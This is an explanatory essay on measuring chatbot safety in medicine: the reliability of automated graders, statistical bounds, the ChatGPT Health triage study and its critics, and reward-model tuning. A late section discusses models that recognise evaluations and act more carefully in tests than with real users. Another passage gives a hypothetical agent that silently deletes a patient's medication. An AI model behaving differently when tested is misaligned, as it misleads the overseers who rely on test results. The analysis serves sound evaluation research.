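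In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in a supportive way. A doctoral student in psychology and a student of business informatics rated 50 answers, and the researchers compared three candidate graders with them. The best grader agreed with the two students at kappas of 0.57 and 0.61. It then scored the answers that four set-ups each gave to 500 prompts. The main result, a 28.1 per cent improvement in the quality of refusals, comes from those scores. The researchers used the kappas to choose a grader and did not claim that it was as reliable as a person. Choosing the best of three graders on the same 50 answers also tends to inflate its kappa slightly.

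In some studies, the experts do not rate any of the AI's answers. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, consulted psychologists and psychiatrists on seven yes-or-no criteria for answers to users who show signs of psychosis. Two raters without clinical training, who had received guidance from clinicians, then applied the criteria to 64 answers and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers compared the automated graders only with these two people's ratings, not with any clinician's.

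### As good as another expert?

Experts disagree among themselves, so no grader can agree with all of them. Developers usually argue that a grader is good enough if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. By this reasoning, using the grader is like adding another expert to the panel, and a pharmacist isn't considered unqualified for disagreeing with her colleagues as often as they disagree with each other.

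GPT-4o meets this standard almost exactly as a grader for VERA-MH, the test of chatbots' responses to suicide risk. In the February 2026 study, Bentley had GPT-4o fill in the same 30-item form as the clinicians for all 90 conversations. Clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, and GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 with GPT-4o added as a rater. Bentley also reports an alpha of 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' majority verdict, but this is not comparable with the 0.77 because a majority of three is less noisy than one clinician's rating.

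However, a grader can meet this standard and still be much too lenient. Suppose two pharmacists each reject 150 of 1,000 answers, and 100 of those are the same answers. They agree on 90 per cent of answers, with a kappa of 0.61. A grader rejects only 75, all of them among the 100 that both pharmacists rejected. It agrees with each pharmacist on 92.5 per cent of answers, with a kappa of 0.63. By both measures, the grader agrees with each pharmacist more than they agree with each other, yet it rejects half as many answers as either of them. If it replaces a panel of five, its leniency affects every score, whereas a lenient pharmacist on the panel would have only one of the five votes.

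The grader also passed 25 answers that both pharmacists rejected, and the kappa does not distinguish clumsy answers from recommendations of a fatal dose. Reese and colleagues show how far one overall figure can differ from the figures for individual criteria. Their two raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and a majority vote of three graders agreed with them at 0.74. The graders' kappa was 0.97 on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion. One model had advised a user who believed that enemies were moving through the light to consider a protective barrier, which might be "physical or metaphysical". These kappas are rough because there were only 64 answers per criterion, but the graders did worst on one of the criteria that matter most for someone with psychosis.

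### Too lenient when information is missing

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested whether models notice that they lack information. Afrasyab, a physician, took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good answer had to acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four models answered, and the same four graded all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab then judged 50 of the answers without seeing the model's name or the graders' verdicts.

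The stricter clinician accepted 52 per cent of the 50 answers and the other accepted 70 per cent. The table shows how many answers each grader judged more leniently or more strictly than each clinician did.

| Grader | Answers accepted | Against the stricter clinician | Against the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 more lenient, 1 stricter | 9 more lenient, 2 stricter |
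| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 more lenient, 2 stricter | 8 more lenient, 3 stricter |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 more lenient, 2 stricter | 8 more lenient, 7 stricter |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 more lenient, 2 stricter | 5 more lenient, 7 stricter |

All four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both clinicians.

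Grok would pass the equal-agreement test against the stricter clinician. It agreed with that clinician on 78 per cent of answers (kappa 0.55), while the two clinicians agreed with each other on 74 per cent (kappa 0.47). Grok was more lenient than that clinician in nine of their eleven disagreements, but its acceptance rate was between the two clinicians' rates. GPT-5.5 accepted more answers than either clinician. It agreed with the more lenient clinician on 78 per cent of answers, again more often than the other clinician did, but its kappa of 0.40 was slightly below the clinicians' 0.47.

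Using several graders did not remove the leniency. All four graders accepted 31 of the answers, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. A panel of models can share a mistake, just as five pharmacists can. Reese and colleagues also found no benefit from pooling grades, since their best single grader, at 0.75, did as well as the majority vote.

A model may also favour its own answers. GPT-5.5 accepted 86 per cent of its own, while the other three graders accepted 70 per cent of them on average. Adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency left a gap of about 10 points, which could be chance in a sample this small. The choice of grader still changed the ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only grader, its own rate of overconfident answers was 14 per cent, the second lowest. When the other three graded it, the rate was 30 per cent, close to the worst model's.

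The study is small, and Afrasyab designed it, rated answers in it and funded it through a company Afrasyab founded. The 50 answers came from only 33 prompts. In Afrasyab's own audit, 14 of these prompts were still answerable after information had been cut from them, and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks where uncertainty was the wrong thing to look for. These flawed prompts do not seem to explain the graders' leniency, because it was greater on the clinical prompts that had lost important information. The clinicians may also have disagreed for good reasons, since one can reasonably want a chatbot either to ask questions before advising or to give conditional advice and say what it doesn't know. How lenient the graders look depends on which of these a developer prefers.

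### Errors in both directions on suicide risk

In Bentley's study, the most common disagreement was in the opposite direction. In 19.8 per cent of the 232 disagreements, GPT-4o reported high potential for harm where a clinician saw best practice. Bentley takes this as a sign that the grader tends to be conservative, but adds that errors in the two directions were about equally common overall. GPT-4o overestimated the harm in 53 of the 1,350 pairs and underestimated it in 61. The most common disagreement could still be an overestimate because about 46 of the 53 overestimates paired "high potential for harm" with "best practice", while the underestimates were spread over two combinations.

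The even balance also hides differences between the dimensions of the rubric. Compared with the clinicians' majority, GPT-4o was more often too harsh than too lenient on whether the chatbot guided users to human help (13.3 against 5.3 per cent of ratings). It was more often too lenient on whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts (10.5 against 6.6 per cent) and on whether it respected the limits of an AI (15.8 against 11.8 per cent). A developer who relied on this grader might change behaviour that clinicians approve of and miss problems that they would mark down.

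For a safety check, the missed cases matter most. Bentley tested four models as graders, and they identified 77 to 85 per cent of the cases that a majority of the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. Running the same grader again would not reveal the rest, because each model's ratings were almost perfectly consistent over five runs, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98.

These results come from an earlier version of VERA-MH and from simulated conversations with ten invented adult users. The clinicians also shared an employer and training, which may have raised their agreement with each other and with a grader that used the same form. A developer cannot infer from either study whether its own grader will be lenient or harsh, and has to measure this for its own task, preferably for each criterion.

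### Tests for replacing a rater

Many developers compare two agreement figures, which can mislead when the sample is small. Grok's kappa of 0.55, for instance, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.77. Researchers have developed formal tests to address this problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test that takes each human rater in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining raters. The test gives the model a small allowance because the model is cheaper. If the model wins at least half of these comparisons, the test counts replacing the raters as justified.

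This requires people who have rated the same items, which large projects often lack. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is for data in which different people rated different items. It compares agreement within an all-human panel with agreement within a panel of people and a model. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not worse by more than a set margin. The paper recommends repeating the test for each new task.

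Both tests make the equal-agreement argument more rigorous, but they share its weaknesses. The lenient grader in the pharmacy example would beat both pharmacists under the 2025 rule, because it agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* also states that it can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters. A developer should therefore publish how many answers the grader and the experts each rejected, and count how often the grader accepted an answer the experts rejected and how often it did the reverse. The developer should also test the grader on a separate set of answers that experts consider dangerous.

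### Losses at each stage

The grader is only one part of an automated check. Often a model also writes the test cases, and another plays the user. In August 2026, Caban proposed a way to think about the combined effect:

*V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃*

V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ that of the simulated users and V₃ that of the judgement, each between 0 and 1. If a check loses 30 per cent of its validity at the first stage, 20 per cent at the second and 25 per cent at the third, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 per cent remains, even though each loss might seem tolerable on its own.

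Caban calls the formula a heuristic bound, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the losses are independent, and he warns that the true validity may be lower still when one company's models do all three jobs. The formula also treats validity as something that can be divided into shares, which is debatable. When he applied it to four well-known benchmarks for AI agents, he couldn't fill in V₃ for any of them. Three use a fixed rule, so there is no second rater to compare with, and nobody has published a comparison with people for the fourth.

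A fixed rule can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. Caban's example is a program that grades answers to a question about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. The formula is therefore more useful as a reminder to check every stage than for calculating a score.

Caban's survey has a similar limitation. The 26 of 55 papers that report no chance-corrected agreement include some that score with fixed rules, and five of the 55 ran no rating study, so the count overstates how many neglected to report it. To check his own coding, Caban also had three language models code all 55 papers. The four raters agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha 0.834), but much less on whether that statistic suited the study (alpha 0.549). About a tenth of the quotations the models gave as evidence were not in the papers.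 Reese and colleagues' graders likewise did well when the answer was plain in the text and poorly when the criterion needed interpretation.

### Correcting the grader with a small expert sample

A developer can choose between a small set of expert ratings, which gives an imprecise score, and a large set of automated ones, which may be biased. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes this dilemma and a way to use both sets. The method, prediction-powered inference, was introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. It corrects for the graders' bias instead of trying to build a perfect grader, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains.

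*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for pass-or-fail marks:

*corrected pass rate = grader's pass rate on all the answers − (grader's pass rate − experts' pass rate) on the answers that both rated*

Suppose the medicines company uses an automated grader to mark 10,000 answers, and the grader passes 92 per cent. On a random sample of 200 that the pharmacists also rate, the grader passes 90 per cent and the pharmacists pass 81 per cent. The grader's pass rate is 9 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 92 − 9 = 83 per cent.

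The estimate is less precise than a sample of 10,000 suggests, because the 9-point correction rests on only 200 answers. For each of these, the company subtracts the pharmacists' mark from the grader's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95 per cent margin of error from the expert sample alone is

*1.96 × 0.4 ÷ √200 = 0.055*

or 5.5 points either way. The other part of the calculation, the grader's pass rate on the 10,000 answers, adds very little, and the total margin is about 5.6 points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 89 per cent. Having the grader mark another 90,000 answers would hardly narrow this range, whereas four times as many expert ratings would roughly halve it.

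In this example, the grader has not helped at all, because the pharmacists' 200 marks alone give 81 per cent with a margin of 5.4 points. The method corrects well for a steady bias, so the problem is the grader's inconsistency rather than its leniency. A standard deviation of 0.4 means that it disagreed with the pharmacists on about 34 of the 200 answers, being too lenient on 26 and too harsh on 8. If it had been too lenient on 18 and never too harsh, the correction would still be 9 points, but the margin would fall to about 4.

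*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes PPI++, a refinement that gives the grader's marks less weight when they add little information. Here the best weight is a little under a half, which gives an estimate of 82 per cent with a margin of 5.1 points. In the paper's simulations, ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected grader scores showed differences that weren't there, while the corrected tests kept such false alarms at the intended rate. The paper also cites research in which the correction performed poorly with very few expert ratings, sometimes worse than using those ratings alone, and sets a minimum of 15.

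That minimum is a problem for rare dangers. If one question in a hundred is about an overdose, a random sample of 200 will contain about two. The company can correct its overall pass rate and still know almost nothing about how well the grader judges answers about overdoses, so it has to collect expert ratings of those answers separately. The correction also depends on the 200 answers being a random sample of the 10,000. When the company changes the chatbot, it needs a new sample, because the grader's errors may favour one version over another.

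Even with enough ratings, the 83 per cent is only an estimate of the share of answers the pharmacists would have passed if they had read all 10,000. If the pharmacists share a mistake that the grader avoids, the correction treats the difference as the grader's error and moves the score towards their mistake.

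## How far does a passed check carry beyond the cases tested?

Suppose the five pharmacists had found nothing dangerous in any of the chatbot's 300 answers. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in every 200 conversations would still have a 22 per cent chance of getting the same result. Over a million conversations, it would give about 5,000 dangerous answers.

### What a clean record rules out

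If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the test cases are independent of each other, its chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out which failure rates a clean record rules out, statisticians usually look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A failure rate above 3/*n* would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure in the *n* cases, so 3/*n* is a 95 per cent upper bound.

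| Independent cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A thousand clean answers are therefore compatible with 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the check can't show that. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean answers, which would take one pharmacist 2,500 hours to read at five minutes each. If she finds one failure among them, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need about 47,000 answers with only that one failure to support the same claim.

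The formula also holds only if whoever reads the answers notices every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). The automated graders in Bentley's study of suicide risk caught 77 to 85 per cent of the cases that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. If a grader catches 80 per cent of failures and flags none in a thousand answers, the bound is almost 0.4 per cent instead of 0.3.

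### Choosing harder cases

The bound applies only to the kind of conversation the company sampled. Suppose again that one question in a hundred is about an overdose. The company could collect 1,000 overdose questions at random from a pilot version. If it found no dangerous answers, it could say that at most 0.3 per cent of overdose conversations go wrong, or at most 3 in 100,000 of all conversations. It would need 100,000 clean answers from ordinary traffic to show the same thing. But the overdose sample would leave the other 99 per cent of questions untested.

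Hard cases are often not a random sample, because experts wrote them or because the developer, as OpenAI did, picked conversations likely to produce bad replies. The bound then doesn't apply to any wider population. A failure on such a case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. If the chatbot passes every case, that supports only the looser argument that it should also handle easier ones. That argument depends on people being able to tell which cases are hard for a model, and a test of ChatGPT Health in early 2026 showed that they can get this wrong.

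### Thirty-three answers about two illnesses

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it did triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 51.6 per cent of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The figure spread quickly, usually rounded to 52 per cent. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot had failed to send users to the emergency room in 52 per cent of the cases where clinicians thought they needed to go.

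The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and gender, adding or leaving out a relative or friend who played down the symptoms, and adding or leaving out an obstacle to getting care. The chatbot had to answer each of the 960 messages with one letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department at once.

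Three physicians on the research team had independently assigned the correct letters using published guidelines, then settled their differences. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.90). For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring letters, such as C or D. Only four vignettes had D as the sole correct answer, and these four supplied all the emergencies in the headline figure. Each described either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

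| Vignette | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

Sixteen answers about the same asthma attack tell us much less than answers about 16 different emergencies would, because a chatbot that misjudges one variant will probably misjudge the others. Statisticians call such a sample clustered. They estimate how many independent answers it is worth from the size of each cluster, *m*, and the correlation between answers in the same cluster, *ρ*:

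*effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

With 16 answers per vignette and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 64 answers carry as much information as about 8 independent ones (64 ÷ 8.5). Estimated from the counts in the table, the correlation is nearer 0.6, which would leave about 6, though four vignettes are too few to estimate it well. If all 64 answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 51.6 per cent would run from about 39 to 64 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, it runs from roughly 16 to 87 per cent. Even this wider interval assumes that the four vignettes are a random sample of emergencies, which they can't be because they cover only two illnesses.

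One of the study's peer reviewers made much the same point, writing that if the variations hardly affect the answers, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The design does, however, work well for the variants' other purpose, which was to test whether irrelevant details changed the answers to the same vignette. In vignettes with two acceptable letters, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent when a relative or friend played down the symptoms. The researchers accounted for the clustering in their statistical model for this comparison.

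Because a reviewer was worried about the small number of emergencies, the team also tested four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot answered D all 128 times. Adding these to the original 64 answers lowers the under-triage rate from 52 to 17 per cent. Neither figure is the rate for emergencies in general, because the researchers decided how many of each kind to include. The 128 correct answers are also clustered. If they were independent, the upper bound on the under-triage rate for these emergencies would be about 2.3 per cent, but if the chatbot gives all 16 variants of a vignette the same answer, there are effectively only eight cases and the bound is 31 per cent.

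Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness may progress. This is plausible and fits the asthma cases, in which the chatbot often mentioned warning signs and then reassured the patient because he or she could still speak in full sentences. But 28 of the 33 failures involved asthma, so the problem could also be specific to that condition.

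The chatbot also did badly on mild cases. When the right advice was to stay at home, for instance with a sore throat and a mild fever, it recommended seeing a doctor in 65 per cent of answers. When it was given only the symptoms, it did so in 95 per cent. An expert picking hard cases for a test might well have chosen strokes and left out sore throats.

A small change to a message could also stop a safety feature from appearing. ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. In one scenario, the user had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared with all 16 answers to that message, but with none when the message also included normal laboratory results. A developer who tested only the first version would have missed this failure.

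The team then tested seven suicide scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts inverted because they appeared more reliably for users at lower risk. But the team also told its reviewers that no systematic relationship with clinical severity had emerged. The results show that the banner was unreliable, but seven scenarios are too few to establish that it worked backwards.

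### The same vignettes in other formats

The messages to ChatGPT Health were not much like a worried person's question. They instructed the chatbot to use only the information supplied, choose one letter, explain the choice in at most 150 words and give its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this format affects the result. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the reference version of each of the 60 vignettes, without the added relatives or obstacles, in four formats. For two of the formats, a language model had rewritten the vignettes in a patient's words without adding or removing facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the team replaced eight that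 had changed the content or the urgency. Where the models answered in prose, two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as graders, converting each answer's main recommendation into a letter.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, original answer format | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original message, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35% |
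| Patient's words, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words, answer with one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The format made little difference to the overall score but a large difference to the emergency cases. In the original format, eight of 48 answers were under-triaged, all of them about the asthma attack without measurements. When the models replied in prose to a patient's words, under-triage reached 50 per cent, almost exactly the headline figure from the original study, although that study tested different models.

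Every one of those prose answers that a grader marked as under-triage was graded C. For diabetic ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically named the condition, told the user to check glucose and ketones at once and be seen that day, and said to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the user couldn't take them. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice like this, so they marked many of these answers C. A physician on the team judged a sampled answer of this kind safe, and agreed that it recommended C and that the patient needed C. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D all 12 times.

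Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced a separate answer. A difference in scores can therefore come from different advice as well as from different scoring, so they go too far when they write elsewhere that the clinical content of the advice does not change between formats. An answer consisting only of the letter D contains no advice to compare with the prose. A model may also choose the emergency department because it is not allowed to ask about glucose. The experiment shows that the measured rate depends heavily on the format, but the original failures may still have been real.

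Their own first experiment, on 17 scenarios they had language models write, had suggested the opposite. Three of the five models rarely recommended the emergency department for an asthma attack when they had to pick a letter (4, 6 and 0 times out of 25), but did so every time when they answered in prose. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI*. After the second experiment, the researchers changed "not" to "not only" in the title and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage failures.

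The critique also has the weakness it points out in the original. Its 17, 50 and 21 per cent come from the same four vignettes, and the researchers did not calculate margins of error that account for the clustering. The gap between 17 and 21 per cent could easily be noise, and the gap between 17 and 50 depends on how the models handled three or four cases. One physician both checked the rewrites and audited the graders, and the audit covered only 24 answers.

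Most importantly, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health was running on gpt-5-mini, which was not among the six models Fraile Navarro's team tested. The team looked up ChatGPT Health's published answers to the four reference vignettes and found that one, or 25 per cent, was under-triaged. They consider this a fairer comparison with their own results than the 52 per cent. But in the asthma vignette without measurements, the reference version is the only one of the 16 that ChatGPT Health got right. Almost any other version would have raised the under-triage count to two out of four.

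The two teams also disagree about the correct answer for asthma. The physician who audited the critics' study did not think D was the only defensible answer for someone who can still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. Ramaswamy and colleagues base their answer of D on two asthma guidelines and point out that, in the version with measurements, a raised carbon dioxide level and poor airflow are signs of approaching respiratory failure. In both studies, the physicians who set or questioned the standard were also authors. The original three agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their agreement doesn't establish that they were right.

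The Mount Sinai team does not seem to have replied publicly to the critique, but it had answered a similar objection during peer review, when a reviewer suggested letting the chatbot respond freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that single-letter answers give reproducible results and leave less to a grader's interpretation, and they added the restriction to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real users would describe their symptoms less clearly, and that the 52 per cent was therefore probably a lower bound.

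A test of single replies doesn't settle how a chatbot performs in real use, where it can ask for missing information. This was OpenAI's main objection to the study, and a spokesperson said the tool is meant for ongoing conversations in which users add context, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* In the critics' experiment, 37 per cent of the prose answers asked the user at least one question, and 60 per cent made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. Scoring such an answer as final leaves out the rest of the conversation. But some users will read the first reply and close the chat, and neither side has data on how many. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a test can let the model ask before it decides. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field and say their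 own work lacks it too.

### What happens when people use the chatbot

Test messages usually contain everything the model needs. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required every user message to include all the clinical facts that determine the right level of care. This makes the test fair, because the model isn't marked down for missing facts it was never given. But the test then can't show how the model handles a user who leaves out an important fact, which is one of the main ways a conversation can go wrong.

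In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Oxford researchers Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study in which members of the public supplied the facts to general-purpose language models and used them to make medical decisions. The models did well on their own, but people using them did much worse. Healthcare Brew reports that the triage was wrong in most cases. Ranji concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test for such tools is real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

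A calculation shows how a good model can produce such poor results. Suppose users mention the decisive symptom 70 per cent of the time, the model then gives the right advice 95 per cent of the time, and users understand and follow that advice 70 per cent of the time. The outcome is then right in 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 47 per cent of cases. A perfect model would raise this only to 49 per cent, but if the original model asked one good question that led 90 per cent of users to mention the symptom, the figure would rise to 60 per cent. A panel that rates answers to complete messages measures only how often the model gives the right advice once the symptom has been mentioned.

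Even the way a message presents the asker can matter. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* reports a test on 24 cases with warning signs of something serious. Responses dangerously understated the urgency in 10 cases when the prompt was oriented to a patient, 6 when it was oriented to a general physician, and 3 when it was oriented to a specialist. With so few cases, only the difference between the patient and specialist prompts is statistically significant, and barely so. But pharmacists who write test questions will tend to write them like pharmacists, and the result suggests that this could make the chatbot look better than it is.

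Users can't rely on the chatbot's stated confidence to spot its errors either. In the psychiatric study, models under-triaged 23 emergencies and stated high confidence every time. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79 per cent when it was right and 76 per cent when it was wrong, but the difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette.

Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail. If each reply has a 0.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the replies are independent, a 20-reply conversation has a 6 per cent chance of containing at least one dangerous reply, and a 50-reply conversation has a 14 per cent chance. A check of 1,000 first replies with no failures can't rule out either figure. In practice the replies are not independent, because the model bases each one on everything that came before. It may correct itself in response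 to the user's answers, or it may build on an early mistake. To find out which happens, the company must have the panel read whole conversations, and it should count each conversation as one case.

### When the model changes

The bound of 3/*n* applies only to the version of the chatbot that produced the *n* answers. If the company checks 1,000 answers from each of ten monthly versions and finds no failures, it can treat them as one sample of 10,000 only if it assumes that the updates did not affect safety. Otherwise, the evidence for the current version is 1,000 answers, which gives a bound of 0.3 per cent.

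An outside tester may not know that the version has changed. The Mount Sinai team ran its main test from 9 to 11 January 2026 and tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January. The team acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated ChatGPT Health in between. An update could therefore explain some of the contrast between the asthma failures and the perfect score on strokes.

For the same reason, the 52 per cent is a poor guide to newer systems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three later models answered questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. These rates are much lower than 52 per cent, but the cases differed as well as the models, so they don't show how much triage has improved. And 4 out of 50 is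 compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 19 per cent.

Checking every version is expensive. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a service that answers families' questions over WhatsApp after a mother and baby leave hospital. At first, the team gave a language model a list of danger signs and had it decide which messages were emergencies. Any change could make the system worse elsewhere, so the team ran a full evaluation before each one. These evaluations raised costs, tied up several teams and delayed fixes.

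The team then redesigned the system so that the language model only picks out the symptoms in a message, while fixed rules determine how urgent they are. Anyone can read a rule and see which messages a change to it will affect. A new language model still needs testing, but on a narrower task, where experts are less likely to disagree about the right answer. The new system has triaged 152,421 queries, and the team reports no increase in missed emergencies. This design works when a service can list the danger signs in advance. It would be much harder to use for a chatbot that also has to explain, reassure and answer questions nobody foresaw.

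### Actions that the panel does not see

So far, a failure has meant a bad answer, which a pharmacist can find by reading it. Reading the answer is not enough when the system is an agent, meaning that it can also act, for example by sending messages or changing files. Suppose the medicines company lets its chatbot edit users' medication lists and order repeat prescriptions. A woman asks it to take ibuprofen off her list. It replies that it has done so and correctly explains why ibuprofen doesn't go well with her blood-pressure tablets. All five pharmacists would accept that reply, but the chatbot has also deleted the blood-pressure tablets from her list.

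Even with thirty thousand accepted replies, the company could not put an upper limit on how often this kind of failure happens, because the panel never looked for it. The company has to record what the agent did and compare the list before and after. A program can do part of this by flagging every change the user didn't ask for. A pharmacist still has to judge whether an action was appropriate, such as ordering a repeat prescription for someone who had just described a side effect.

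The final list doesn't show everything the agent did, either. The agent may have opened another patient's record on the way, or ordered a medicine twice and cancelled one order. The company will probably run the test with an imitation of the pharmacy's ordering system, so that nobody receives tablets by accident. If the agent orders again when the real system times out, this won't show up in a test where every order goes through immediately.

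### When the model recognises a test

A test may also fail to represent real use because the model can tell the two apart. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Needham and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that large language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. A model may detect a test and still answer as it otherwise would, but a developer can't assume that it will.

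A model can behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive. Numbered options may trigger habits it learned from exam questions, and a neatly written story about a suicidal user may trigger the careful style that its training rewarded. These effects can raise or lower its score. For a safety check, the worry is that the model may be more careful in tests than with users.

In the worst case, a model would never fail when it recognised a test, and the company could learn about failures in real use only from the cases the model mistook for real use. If the model recognised 90 per cent of 3,000 test conversations as tests, the remaining 300 would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate in real use, rather than the 0.1 per cent the company would calculate from all 3,000.

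The company can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by using real questions from a pilot, with the users' permission, including their spelling mistakes and missing details. It can also write each case in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like an ordinary message, and see whether the pharmacists reject more answers to the second. A difference would be a warning, though it could come from the wording instead of from the model recognising a test, as the triage experiments suggest. If there is no difference, the model may have treated both versions as real, or recognised both as tests. Asking the model won't settle which, because its answer may not reflect what influenced its behaviour.

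## Why can tuning to a panel of raters fit the panel instead of safety?

A model can do better in a check than in real use, even if it doesn't recognise the test, because the developer may have tuned it to the people who mark the answers. Suppose the medicines company wants to raise its score from 94 per cent. For three months it rewrites the chatbot's instructions, trains it on answers the pharmacists liked and keeps every change that raises the score, until they accept 99 per cent. The chatbot may now give safer advice, but the score would also rise if it had only become better at writing what these five pharmacists like to read.

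Goodhart's law is the adage, originally from economics, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. How far this applies to the chatbot depends on how the company used the ratings and on what besides safety raises them.

### How ratings become a target

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Training involves far more answers than people could compare, so the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

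*chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))*

An answer with a reward one point higher should win 73 per cent of comparisons. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to give high-reward answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the final stage, the chatbot learns from predictions of what raters would say, and nobody needs to read the answers. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

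A rubric can replace comparisons. An automated grader scores each answer against the criteria, and training pushes the chatbot towards full marks.

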